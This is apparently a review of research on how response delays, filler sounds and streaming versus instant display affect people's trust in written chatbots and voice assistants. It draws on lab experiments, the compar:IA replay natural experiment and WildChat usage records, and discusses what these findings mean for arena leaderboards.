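How people interpret a wait should depend on how difficult the task seems. Efendić and colleagues tested this in two further experiments, each with 100 people, by varying how much information the predictor had about a student or an employee. They told participants that the prediction was easy when the predictor had nine or ten valid facts, and very difficult when it had only one or two. Participants judged slow predictions more accurate than quick ones when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they judged slow predictions less accurate in one experiment and no different in the other.

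Those results combine human and algorithmic predictions, however. Neither experiment found a reliable effect of speed for the algorithm alone, but only about 50 people judged it in each, so a small effect would have been easy to miss. It is therefore reasonable to infer from these studies that people trust a machine more when it is slow at something hard, but the studies don't show it directly. An extra experiment in the supplementary material gives the inference some support. When the researchers described the predictor as having average expertise, participants rated slow predictions more accurate, even if they came from an algorithm. When the researchers described it as an expert, speed made no difference.

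Tan and colleagues' results also fit the theory, since composing a slogan or weighing up a job offer probably seems harder for a computer than adding up sales figures. But both kinds of task in their experiment were open-ended, and the wait had similar effects on each. The experiment supports the theory's claim that a pause before a hard task can look like thought. It included no quick factual questions, so it does not test the claim that a pause before one counts against the chatbot.

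Experience also matters, perhaps more than difficulty. In one of Efendić and colleagues' studies, 236 people each saw 12 football predictions that were either all quick or all slow. The slow algorithm scored 0.44 points lower for quality than the quick one on the first match and 0.78 points lower on the twelfth. In their other studies, an algorithm's first prediction got about the same rating whether it was quick or slow, while a human colleague's speed affected ratings immediately. People seem to learn how long a machine should take only through experience.

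This may be one reason why research on chatbots has produced mixed results. In an experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues (2022), summarised by Chen and colleagues, a delayed reply had opposing effects on the chatbot's social presence and on people's intention to use it, and these effects differed between novices and experienced users. If experience changes how people interpret a pause, a result from 2022 may not hold for the same users a few years later, let alone for people who now use chatbots every day.

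It is also unclear how experience will change people's judgments of fast and slow answers. Tan and colleagues expect that as models get faster, people may stop treating quick answers as shallow. But many chatbots also offer a "fast" mode and a "thinking" mode that takes longer and is often more accurate, so people could correctly learn that the slower mode is better. They would be mistaken to apply this to individual answers and trust one that took 20 seconds over one that took 10, because the difference may have come from a busy server.

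### Telling users what the wait is for

If the problem is that users have to guess what a delay means, a designer could tell them. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which a label such as "Analyzing your request…" made a system seem more transparent and trustworthy. In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) tested such messages with 194 people, who watched a recorded conversation about astronomy. As the researchers intended, most knew little about the subject, so they could not easily judge the answers themselves.

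One chatbot replied after about 0.3 seconds. The other took more time for longer and more complex answers, such as 3.9 seconds for one about supernovae. In half of the conversations, a short message came before each answer. It described the instant chatbot as searching its knowledge base for the best match, and the slower one as using the question to generate an answer from its latest AI model. Participants then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

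| | No message | Message before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instant reply | 5.58 | 6.04 |
| Delayed reply | 5.91 | 5.81 |

The message raised trust in the instant chatbot by almost half a point but did not reliably change trust in the delayed one. Zhang and colleagues propose that ChatGPT has taught people to expect a pause while a model generates text, so an instant answer now seems to need explaining.

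The different claims in the two messages could explain the results just as well. Each message appeared with only one speed, and "knowledge base" may sound more dependable than "latest AI model" however fast the answer comes. To separate the effect of wording from that of speed, the researchers would have had to test both messages at both speeds.

The finding in the left-hand column, that a delay without any message earned more trust than an instant reply, is also shaky. It is significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the expected direction. Participants rated even the delayed chatbot 5.65 out of 7 for speed, so the experiment compares quick replies with very quick ones. Eight of the ten people who tried an earlier version, in which the delay grew by a twentieth of a second per character, had found it too slow.

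A chatbot can also show the reasoning behind its answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people check factual claims, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, using an AI's answer and step-by-step rationale. One group saw the rationale immediately, another saw it after a short delay that depended on its length, and a third had to press a button to see it. The groups accepted the answer 89%, 95% and 88% of the time, respectively, and rated their trust in it 3.92, 3.91 and 4.03 out of 5. None of these differences was significant.

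With about 23 people per group, that is weak evidence that timing has no effect. It does suggest that timing matters less than wording. The same participants accepted 96% of answers when the rationale ended with a sentence expressing certainty and 84% when it ended with one expressing hesitation. (Each person saw both kinds of sentence, which makes that comparison more sensitive.)

Sun and colleagues also put a mistake in half of the rationales, and acceptance fell only from 94% to 86%. Readers may have noticed the mistakes and still accepted the answers, because in the paper's example the answer is right in both versions. The flawed rationale places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. Accepting that answer is not overreliance, and a reader who knew where Miami is could reasonably ignore the faulty reasoning.

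### Time for the user to think

Besides interpreting the delay, people might use it to think. That would be more valuable, because better thinking should help them reject wrong answers, while a change in how they feel about an answer may not.

The most direct test is in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019). The researchers point out that speed is clearly good in a word processor but may be the wrong goal when an algorithm advises on decisions such as whether to grant a prisoner parole. Park's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), describes the experiments. Participants made simple visual judgements, some online and some in person, with advice from an accurate or inaccurate algorithm. The researchers varied how long the algorithm took, and when it was slower, people followed accurate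 algorithms more and inaccurate ones somewhat less.

In signal-detection terms, that is a rise in d′. Suppose a user follows an accurate algorithm's advice 70% of the time and an inaccurate one's 40% of the time. If slower responses moved these figures to 80% and 36%, d′ would increase from 0.78 to 1.20. The threshold c would also fall, from −0.14 to −0.24, because the gain on good advice is larger than the drop on bad advice. These invented figures illustrate a pattern that the word "somewhat" suggests, in which slower responses may make people better at telling good advice from bad and also more willing to follow advice in general. If so, slower responses mostly benefit users of good systems and give users of bad ones a little protection.

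In interviews, participants said they had used the wait to think about the task, to consider how they and the algorithm had each arrived at an estimate, and to compare the two. This could explain why Park's results differ so much from Efendić and colleagues'. Someone who only reads that an algorithm was slow learns nothing else from the delay, while someone who waits with the picture in front of them can make their own estimate and then compare it with the algorithm's.

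But it also limits how far the result carries over to chatbots. People usually ask a chatbot about something they don't know, and they can't work out the boiling point of an unfamiliar solvent by thinking for twenty seconds. Only five of Tan and colleagues' participants, all with the nine-second wait, mentioned using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question. Park's participants were also assessing the quality of a whole algorithm, which is easier than finding the one wrong sentence in an answer from a system that is usually right.

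A chatbot could make better use of the wait by giving the user a task. For an educational product, Tan and colleagues suggest asking, "What would you expect the answer to include?" The learner could then compare the answer with their own expectation, much as Park's participants did, and would be more likely to notice any mismatch.

Time after an answer appears may be more useful than time before it, because the reader then has something to check. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether texts were true and whether an AI had written them. Judgements that took longer than the median of 34 seconds were right about truth 74.1% of the time, and quicker ones 67.3% of the time. For authorship, the figures were 56.4% and 47.8%. But the researchers did not control how long people took. Careful people may be both slower and more accurate, in which case making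 careless people wait would not help. The researchers call the comparison exploratory and say that it gives a reason to try forced pauses but does not prove that they work.

A written answer stays on the screen, so users can already take this time without a designer delaying the first word. A forced pause might make them take it, though. Tan and colleagues cite a study of a milder way to slow readers down, by highlighting contested or low-confidence claims in colour. People skimmed when there were too few highlights and found them a burden when there were too many.

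Waiting can also make checking harder. In another study that Tan and colleagues cite, adding half a second to every action in a data-visualisation program made people explore the data less widely and notice less in it. Checking a chatbot's answer often means asking it for a source, then asking about the source, and a 20-second wait applies to each step. Twelve of Tan and colleagues' participants, seven of them in the 20-second group, said that they had changed their habits because of the delay. Some put more into each prompt or sent fewer prompts, and some double-checked the output. The total number of prompts did not fall in the experiment, but participants were being paid to finish a task. In records from public chatbots, however, Chen and colleagues found that people asked fewer follow-up questions when replies were slower.

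### Artificial delays

If people find slower answers more thoughtful, a company could improve its ratings by delaying its answers, as Tan and colleagues' server did for the experiment. Companies have slowed products down before. *Slower by Design*, a blog post that quotes press coverage, reports that Wells Fargo slowed the eye scanner in its banking app because customers did not realise that it had worked. It also mentions travel sites, mortgage calculators and security checks.

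Tan and colleagues discuss this as a possible form of deception, using two ideas from other researchers. In "performative deliberation", a system hesitates or slows its pacing to imitate mental effort, so users overestimate how much reasoning went into the answer. In benevolent deception, a designer misleads users for their own good. An analysis of benevolent deception covers the designer's motive, means and opportunity. With delays, the opportunity is that users can't see how long the computer really took.

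Susser's *Decision Time* distinguishes the duration of an automated decision, which is how long it takes to reach, from lived time, which is how people experience its speed. An artificial delay, unlike an honest one, lengthens only the lived time, and the user draws a false conclusion about the duration.

How much this matters depends on what the user does with the false belief. Wells Fargo's customers may have believed that an eye scan takes longer than it does, but they wanted to know whether the scan had happened, and the delay correctly convinced them that it had. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction wants to know whether the answer is right. If a built-in pause makes right and wrong answers seem equally well considered, they would accept more of both and be no better at telling them apart.

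Tan and colleagues' flat trust ratings suggest this danger may be small, at least for delays of a few seconds and tasks like theirs, though such ratings are an imperfect guide to reliance. Tan and colleagues also expect novices to be more likely than experts to overtrust a slow answer. Efendić and colleagues' football bets give that some support, since people who knew less about the league relied more on speed, but they favoured the quick predictions.

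A delay meant to help the user think is easier to defend than one meant to make the answer seem more thoughtful. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the company disclosed its reason. Telling users that the pause gives them time to decide what they think first would, if anything, make it more useful, but telling them that it is there to make the answer seem more thoughtful would defeat its purpose. Tan and colleagues take a similar position. They think that delays from real computing need little justification, but that companies should tell users when they shape the timing on purpose, or let them control it. They add that even a short artificial wait can create its own risks in health care, finance or safety.

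Disclosing the reason for a delay only helps if the reason is true. Zhang and colleagues call their messages "justifications" rather than explanations because the messages did not have to describe how the system really worked. Both of their chatbots showed prepared answers. One gave an invented reason for its delay, that it was generating a reply from its latest AI model, and still seemed more transparent to people than a chatbot with no message.

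Unaltered response times can also mislead users. Efendić and colleagues point out that a response time can fluctuate at random and still lead people to adopt or reject an algorithm's advice. A company could hide such fluctuations by starting every answer after the same delay. This would also suit users, who lose confidence when a system is unexpectedly fast or slow, according to research that Tan and colleagues cite. But if a reasoning model takes longer on questions that are hard for it, a fixed delay would also hide one of the few outward signs that an answer might need checking.

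## Laboratory experiments on delay in spoken conversation

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people rated a chatbot's answers as slightly more thoughtful when they had waited nine seconds for them. People in conversation usually answer within a fraction of a second, and most callers would ask whether the line had dropped after nine seconds of silence on the telephone. A delay that seems thoughtful on a screen may therefore seem like a sign of a problem in a spoken conversation.

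### How quickly people answer each other

*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reviews measurements of the gap between one person's turn and the next. The typical gap is about 200 milliseconds, but people need at least 600 milliseconds to prepare a single word. They must therefore predict how the other person's sentence will end and plan their reply while that person is still talking.

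The average gap before an answer depends on the language and on how researchers measure it. Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found averages of 7 milliseconds in Japanese, 236 in English and 468 in Danish. They worked from video and counted a nod or an intake of breath as the start of an answer, which shortens the gaps. Other studies of English found averages of 410 to 480 milliseconds. The longest average is 750 milliseconds, which *Expanded transition spaces* reports for answers to 62 questions in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language.

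A long gap before a reply often signals an unwelcome answer. Levinson and Torreira quote a telephone caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence and says, "Probably not." When English speakers respond to requests, offers and invitations, acceptances mostly come quickly, but after a gap of about 700 milliseconds or more, refusals and other unwelcome responses are more common.

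Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, tested whether people use this pattern as they listen. They took 120 requests, offers, proposals and invitations from recorded Dutch phone calls and added a "yes" or a "no" after either 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. While 32 people listened, the researchers recorded a brain response that is stronger when a word is unexpected. A quick "no" produced a stronger response than a quick "yes", but after a one-second gap there was no such difference. Afterwards, only one participant mentioned the timing of the replies, so a delay can apparently change what listeners expect without their noticing.

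A long silence before a voice assistant gives a fact, such as the boiling point of water, suggests doubt rather than reluctance. Brennan and Williams's listeners also took long silences before factual answers as a sign of doubt. A user may also suspect that the machine didn't hear the question or has stopped working. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which replies began to feel unnatural after two seconds and silences of more than four seconds suggested that communication had broken down. It also cites studies in which users of robots and virtual agents interpreted a long delay as an error.

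### Where a voice system loses time

Many voice systems answer in several steps. The system has to detect when the user has finished talking. A speech recogniser then turns the recording into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. If some of these programs run on a company's servers, the question and the reply also have to cross the network.

Detecting when the user has finished is hard because people pause mid-sentence. Waiting for a longer silence delays every answer, but waiting for a shorter one makes the system more likely to interrupt. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Too Slow to Be Useful?*, had nine people talk to an Amazon Echo speaker, and almost all of them complained that it sometimes cut them off. In ChatGPT's earlier voice systems, a separate program called a turn detector decided when the user had finished, and according to OpenAI,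 the much larger language model could not start work until then.

Maslych and colleagues built a chain of this kind and ran the recogniser and the language model on their own computer. On average, the agents began to reply 1.47 seconds after the user finished. That figure excludes the time needed to detect the end of the user's turn, because users marked it by pressing a button. Commercial assistants took between 0.77 and 3.09 seconds in a 2021 study that Huang and colleagues cite.

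Models that take in and produce speech directly save time because they don't convert it to text and back. GPT-Live, a voice model for ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in July 2026, also needs no turn detector because it can listen and talk at once. Sweezy (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*, compares the delays of the older arrangement to those of a walkie-talkie. GPT-Live can also say "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is speaking, much as people do. Levinson and Torreira examined 200 moments in American phone calls when both people were talking and found that 73% involved a sound or word of this sort.

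The shortest response delay reported by a manufacturer is Google's figure for Gemini 4 Live, released on December 2, 2026. McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, reports that it starts to speak after 0.39 seconds, over three times faster than the version Google released in September. That is about as quick as a person, since English speakers arranging travel by telephone leave gaps of about 0.38 seconds, according to one of the studies that Levinson and Torreira review.

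But the time to the first sound can be much shorter than the time to the answer. GPT-Live passes questions that need a web search or more reasoning to a larger model, and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. A user who asks for a train time might hear "let me look that up" after a third of a second, then wait another eight seconds for the answer. Maslych and colleagues add that processing speech directly doesn't reduce delays caused by a poor connection, and that web searches and step-by-step reasoning make answers slower again. They expect delays to return as people ask systems to do more.

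### Three delays and nine virtual agents

Earlier experiments on delay mostly used scripted answers, recordings or a hidden human operator. Maslych and colleagues let people talk freely to agents running on the language model Llama 3.1. The 54 participants, whose average age was 22, wore a virtual reality headset and spoke to nine characters as they returned a shirt to a shop, checked in to a hotel and collected material in a museum for a school assignment on human rights.

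Each character took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to reply. During the wait, some characters stood silently, others had a rotating icon above their heads and made a processing sound, and the rest touched their chin or the back of their head and said something like "Hmm, let's see..." Every participant met all nine combinations of delay and behavior, and the researchers varied which character had which combination. As in Tan and colleagues' experiment, the researchers created the longer waits by holding back the reply, so slower characters did no extra processing.

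After each conversation, participants rated their agreement with six statements. The table's middle column shows how much of the variation in each rating the delay explained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), after setting aside the effect of what the character did during the wait. The last column lists the delays whose ratings differed reliably when the characters waited in silence.

| What participants rated | Variation explained by delay | Delays that differed reliably |
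|---|---|---|
| Quick to start responding meaningfully | 0.42 | All three from each other |
| Good impression | 0.13 | 1.5 and 6.5 seconds |
| Felt absorbed | 0.11 | 1.5 and 6.5; 4 and 6.5 seconds |
| Willing to interact again | 0.07 | 1.5 and 6.5 seconds |
| Reliable, competent and interactive | 0.07 | 1.5 and 6.5 seconds |
| Felt awkward, scared and strange | 0.02 | 1.5 and 6.5 seconds |

Every difference favored the faster characters, but delay changed how slow a character seemed much more than how competent it seemed. Maslych and colleagues write that delay affects trust, but their closest measure of trust was one statement that a character was "reliable, competent, and interactive". A character that takes 6.5 seconds to answer is almost by definition less interactive, so participants could have rated it lower without doubting what it said.

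The researchers conclude that delays above four seconds make conversations significantly worse, and they advise designers to stay below that. But apart from how quick the characters seemed, none of the ratings differed reliably between 1.5 and 4 seconds, and only absorption differed between 4 and 6.5. With only three delays to compare, the experiment can show that 6.5 seconds is worse than 1.5, but not at what point between them conversations start to get worse. It also can't show whether people would prefer a system as fast as Gemini 4 Live, since the quickest characters took almost four times as long to reply.

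The participants' overall preferences were clearer. Afterwards, 31 of the 54 chose a character that had replied in 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and 33 chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds as their least favourite. If speed had made no difference, about 18 would have made each choice. The researchers hadn't told participants that the characters differed in speed, but 25 said they chose their favourite because it responded quickly. About a third complained that their least favourite character had not moved while they waited for it to reply.

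### Filling the silence

Saying "Hmm, let's see..." with a thinking gesture made the characters seem to respond faster when the delay was 4 or 6.5 seconds. The icon and sound did not reliably have this effect. The researchers included the word "meaningfully" in the statement about speed so that participants would not count the "hmm" as a response. Participants still felt that the real answer came sooner, although its timing was the same.

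The fillers had little other effect. Neither one reliably improved absorption, impression, discomfort, competence or willingness to return compared with silence at the same delay. The researchers had planned the sample size to detect medium-to-large effects, so they could have missed small ones. When participants saw all three kinds of wait side by side in a video, 35 ranked the human-like gesture and phrase first, 12 the icon and sound, and 7 the silence. One reason they gave for liking the voice was that it showed the character had heard them. Two participants at first took the icon for a sign of an error.

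Earlier studies of fillers had mixed results. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) cites one in which users preferred fillers to silence when the wait was the same, and another in which voice agents seemed less intelligent when they used fillers. The type of filler may explain some of the difference. According to Maslych and colleagues' review, a bare "uh" can make a robot seem less intelligent and less likable, while "let me think" with a matching gesture covers the delay without these effects. Users also responded better to phrases that refer to the task, such as "I've found a flight for you", than to silence.

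In the experiment by Maslych and colleagues, fillers such as "Hmm, let's see..." were unrelated to the quality of the answer, because the software was only holding back a reply. The researchers warn that people trust humanlike systems more and forgive them more easily, which could discourage people from checking answers in fields such as medicine. They suggest humanlike fillers for social and entertainment uses, and a neutral signal or none at all where accuracy matters more than being liked. This advice is sensible but untested, since the experiment did not measure whether people checked answers. The fillers did not reliably raise competence ratings, which is slightly reassuring.

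### A smart speaker with a person behind it

Huang and colleagues tested a much longer delay. In September 2019 they connected an Echo speaker to a person in another room, who read a transcript of what the user had said, typed a reply within 25 seconds and had the speaker read it out. Across 350 turns, replies took 17.68 seconds on average, about 90 times as long as the typical gap between speakers in human conversation.

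The nine users were dissatisfied with the speed, rating it 2.56 out of 5, but rated the accuracy of the answers 4.0. Five thought the system was better than two automated chatbots they had tried on the same speaker, three thought it was about as good, and one thought it was worse. So users will put up with a very slow voice if they think its answers are good enough.

This is not evidence that slowness itself helped. The answers came from people, who could guess what a garbled question meant, and the users knew they were talking to a person. Efendić and colleagues found that people judge slow answers more favorably when they come from a human than from an algorithm. Some of the pairs were also friends. The accuracy rating reflects only the users' impressions, because the researchers did not have the answers checked. In one transcript, the speaker told a user that there were nine planets because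 the person typing believed that Pluto counted, and the user moved on to another question.

Another user was more suspicious. This user asked how much wood a woodchuck could chuck, was told 300 pounds, and asked where the number came from. The person typing admitted making it up. When a second answer cited a wildlife expert, the user asked if that was made up too. The two were roommates, who may challenge each other more readily than a customer challenges a product. Still, the exchange shows that a listener can question spoken answers even after a long wait for each one.

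### Whether a pause ever helps a listener

None of these spoken experiments found any benefit from delay itself, and none measured whether users caught wrong answers. Studies of written answers provide some evidence on both points, through Tan and colleagues' ratings of thoughtfulness and Park and colleagues' finding that a slower algorithm helped people tell good advice from bad.

The difference may come partly from the tasks. Efendić and colleagues found that people gave slow predictions more credit only when the problem seemed difficult, and Maslych and colleagues used easy errands. A hotel receptionist who takes 6.5 seconds to find a booking seems slow, and nobody would expect the delay to improve the answer. A fairer test would ask a voice assistant for something hard, such as whether to refinance a loan, and compare a short pause with a long one. Users might then assume the assistant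 was thinking during the silence, as long as something showed that it had heard them.

The experiment with the virtual agents could have tested whether participants caught errors. In the museum, participants asked about the Cyrus Cylinder, an ancient Persian artefact, and the American civil rights movement, and a small language model generated the replies live. The model could easily have got a date wrong. The researchers could also have planted mistakes at each of the three delays and asked participants afterwards what they had believed. This would have shown whether slower replies made people more careful or just more impatient.

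The position of a pause probably matters too. As with written answers, people may benefit more from time to think once they have something to check, so a pause after an important claim, such as a dose or a date, might help a listener more than a pause before the answer. The experiments on spoken delay varied only the wait before the answer and did not test pauses within it.

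## Votes and usage records from public chatbots

People in experiments usually sit through a delay because they are paid to finish the task. People who use a public chatbot ask their own questions and can leave at any time, so their records show whether the way an answer arrives matters in ordinary use. These records cover only written answers. The most useful come from compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena, where a visitor types a question and two anonymous chatbots answer side by side. The visitor can then vote for one or call them equal before finding out which models they were. Visitors need no account, and many are students. By February 2026, visitors had cast over 250,000 votes, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026).

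### An accidental experiment

Many visitors ask compar:IA the same questions, such as what the capital of France is. In March 2026 its developers began storing the answers to opening questions to save the cost of generating them again. When a visitor asked a stored question and the same model came up, the server randomly chose between replaying a stored answer and having the model write a new one, which streamed onto the screen.

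The developers wanted replays to look like ordinary streaming, so their code sent each stored answer in pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each piece. But a server fault cut the pause short whenever the other chatbot produced text. As a result, the median replay took 0.3 seconds from start to finish, while the median fresh answer to the same set of questions took 4.3 seconds. The developers fixed the fault in October 2026.

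Chen and colleagues realised that this amounted to an experiment, since a random number decided how an answer appeared. Comparing quick answers with slow ones normally reveals little about the effect of speed, because hard questions get long answers and reasoning models are both slow and strong. The randomisation seems to have worked. For the same model and question, replays and fresh answers went to visitors with similar experience of the site at similar times of day, and the replays were only 1.3% longer. The main difference from a designed experiment is that the researchers had to use public records, which omit some conversations, to work out which answers the server could have replayed.

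Their main analysis covers 1,005 decisive votes, meaning votes that picked a winner, from 16 March to 18 May 2026. In words, the equation they estimated is:

left answer wins = β × (left replayed − right replayed) + adjustments for the week, the pair of models and the question + chance

The first term is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if it lost. The bracket is 1 if the server replayed only the left answer, −1 if it replayed only the right one, and 0 if it replayed both or neither. β is therefore the change in an answer's chance of winning when the server replays it. The adjustments are there because replays became more common in April, and because some models and questions produced more replays than others. (The weekly adjustment also allows for which of the two answers the server could have replayed.)

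### The same words, streamed and replayed

β came out at −25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4, so the true value probably lies between about −17 and −34. An answer that would otherwise have an even chance of winning would win only about 24% of the time as a replay. Four other versions of the analysis gave losses of between 23.7 and 30.3 points.

Replays and fresh answers might still differ slightly in wording, so the researchers also compared votes on 265 stored answers that received decisive votes in both forms. The same text won 57% of these votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared almost at once. The server did not fully randomise this comparison, because each text had to appear fresh before it could be replayed. However, the gap was about as large (28 percentage points) for the 44 texts whose every appearance, fresh or replayed, had been subject to the random draw.

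Voters could also tick reasons for their choice. When an answer was replayed word for word, they were 23.2 points less likely to call it complete, 12.2 points more likely to call it superficial, and 7.0 points more likely to call it incorrect, with each rating measured relative to the answer beside it.

This is the opposite of what compar:IA's designers had expected of fast answers, and closer to the labor illusion that Buell and Norton found. It also fits Anderl and colleagues' finding that people believed an answer more when they watched a chatbot type it than when they read it on an encyclopedia page. Efendić and colleagues found that people trusted an algorithm less when it was slow, but their algorithm gave a single prediction, and participants had no text to watch.

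The experiment also tests only one aspect of speed, which is whether an answer appears all at once or streams in. compar:IA shows the two answers together once both models have begun to reply, so a replayed answer probably appeared no sooner than the first words of the answer beside it. Visitors saw one complete answer next to one that was still growing. The result therefore does not show that people distrust a chatbot that starts quickly.

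### Other explanations for the gap

Visitors vote by comparing two answers, so a replay might lose only because the other answer was visibly being written. Chen and colleagues tested this with the thumbs-up button, which visitors can press for a single answer. Fresh answers shown next to other fresh answers got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay next to a fresh answer, but only 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay. So about half of the penalty remained when neither answer was visibly being written. Ordinary chatbots show one answer at a time, so the effect there is probably smaller than the votes suggest.

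Many of the questions were trivial, and the ten most common made up 62% of the answers the server could have replayed. People probably had little reason to prefer one version of a trivial answer over another, but they cast few votes on these questions. More than half of the decisive votes (545 of 1,005) compared answers that averaged over 1,500 characters, and in these the replay lost 48 points. For answers under 300 characters it lost 19 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. This difference may not be reliable, since a more direct test found no clear link between the penalty and answer length.

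A block of text that fills the screen in a third of a second may also look canned. These answers were in fact stored, but they were no worse for it, since the same words had done well an hour or so earlier. People may also trust an answer more when they think they see effort behind it, or find text easier to follow when it arrives gradually. The data cannot separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could, in which everyone sees the same answer at the same pace and half are told that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If the advantage of streaming shrinks for that half, people were inferring effort.

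The votes' most important limitation as evidence about accuracy is that they are not fact checks. Voters chose "incorrect" at the same time as they chose a loser, and may have ticked it to justify a preference they already had. The researchers also didn't determine which of the 265 texts contained errors, so we don't know whether voters who called a replay incorrect were mistaken or whether the replay had helped them notice, or at least report, a real error. Instant display seems to have made people less willing to accept an answer, but we can't tell from the votes whether it changed their ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones (d′ in signal-detection terms). Streaming may therefore make errors easier to miss, but only in the sense that it seems to make people more willing to accept any answer.

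### When the server was busy

Chen and colleagues studied how long streamed answers took in 324,029 compar:IA conversations from February 2025 to May 2026, in which the median answer took 20 seconds. They worked out how long each model usually needed for a given amount of text and counted an answer as slow if it took longer. Because something in the question could also slow an answer, they looked at how slow the same model had been for other visitors that day. A busy provider delays everyone, but one visitor's question doesn't affect how long others wait.

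Slower answers were not detectably more likely to win the vote. Based only on delays caused by congestion, doubling the response time changed an answer's chance of winning by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 points, so a large benefit is unlikely but a moderate penalty is possible. Visitors also gave slower answers slightly fewer thumbs-up. The answer next to a slow one got slightly more, apparently because people rated the finished answer while they waited for the other.

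This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, whose participants found answers more thoughtful after a longer wait for the first word. compar:IA shows neither answer until both models have started, so its visitors could not tell which model had kept them waiting or favor it for the delay.

Longer waits did make visitors less likely to continue. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of conversations, and each doubling of the wait lowered that rate by about 1.3 percentage points. Almost all of the drop came from the slowest conversations. The rate hardly changed across the fastest 80%, where typical waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds, but it was 3.6 points lower in the slowest 10%, where the typical wait was 111 seconds. The result was similar when the researchers compared the same visitor's quicker and slower conversations.

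compar:IA's visitors know that they are testing chatbots, so the third study used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record them. It covers 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025. The median reply took 6 seconds, and users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. Here the researchers compared replies that came from different models in the same hour. When a reply took about twice as long as usual, users were roughly one point less likely to continue.

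The WildChat effect varied more between models than the overall figure shows. It was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models, but for GPT-4 and later models, which supplied most of the replies, the simple comparison showed a much smaller effect and the one based on congestion showed none. The two sites also differed in which delays mattered. In WildChat, most of the loss came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest, whereas compar:IA's visitors tolerated all but the longest waits, perhaps because people who have chosen to compare two chatbots expect to wait. It is also unclear whether people who stopped after a slow reply gave up on useful questions or dropped ones they didn't much care about.

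### What this means for leaderboards

Companies and researchers use votes like compar:IA's to rank models, usually with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses, much as chess ratings do. If one model's answers appear as replays more often than another's, it will rank lower even if its writing is no worse. The effect on compar:IA's own ranking was probably small, because only 474 of the decisive votes in the study were between a replay and a fresh answer, a tiny fraction of the site's total. But replaying stored answers saves money, and other techniques that make text appear much faster could have a similar effect.

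Arenas already adjust for some features of presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking on Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind, changed when the group controlled for the length and formatting of answers. The site, now called Arena, still applies a style control, but its *FAQ* does not mention delivery speed. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) adjusted 127,092 compar:IA votes for formatting, length and vocabulary, and 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning. A replay hurt an answer far more than plain formatting did, since a loss of 25.8 points from an even chance cuts the odds by about two-thirds. Their adjustments did not cover how the answers appeared on screen.

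Votes are fairer when every answer is displayed in the same way. *Copilot Arena*, which collects programmers' preferences between two pieces of suggested code, holds both back until both are ready. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the longer a pair took, the less likely programmers were to accept either suggestion. They therefore began to favour quicker pairs of models, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. The votes don't capture this effect of delay, because a wait that slows both answers can't change which one wins. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing the rate of follow-up questions alongside the votes, which would be useful if the ranking is meant to describe a service but not relevant if it is meant to describe the quality of the text.

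Adjusting for style or speed does not make users' preferences a measure of accuracy. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven tests of capability and found no evidence that the adjusted rankings matched the tests better than the raw ranking did. Three experts judged 100 pairs of answers from an arena for chatbots that search the web, and agreed with the users' choice 68% of the time, excluding ties, where guessing would give 50%. *Search Arena* (2025) treats votes as a matter of personal preference. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites research in which votes mostly reward answers that seem helpful and only weakly penalise false ones. Termignon and colleagues note that some visitors may not read both answers carefully before voting.

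### How often people question an answer

Outside an arena, the closest thing to a vote is the user's next message. Biswas and Lin classified 489,283 messages and found that 368,644 responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user asked the chatbot to support its answer or disputed it. The rate was 25.2% in WildChat and 30.3% in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had made public. People may be more inclined to share conversations in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake, so the WildChat rate is probably closer to ordinary use.

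Even that figure overstates how often users question answers, because it leaves out every answer that got no reply. In WildChat, about 17% of replies questioned the answer before them, and users replied to only about 39% of answers. Multiplying the two suggests that users visibly questioned about 7% of answers. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different parts of WildChat. It also depends on the language model's labels. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89% of the labels for requests for support and 92% of those for disputes, but nobody estimated how many such messages the model had missed.

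Questioning also clusters in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. That tenth included 14.0% of conversations about technical problems but only 5.2% of those about writing, probably because users notice code that doesn't run sooner than a wrong date in an essay. Users who ask about history or health may therefore question answers less often than the overall rate implies.

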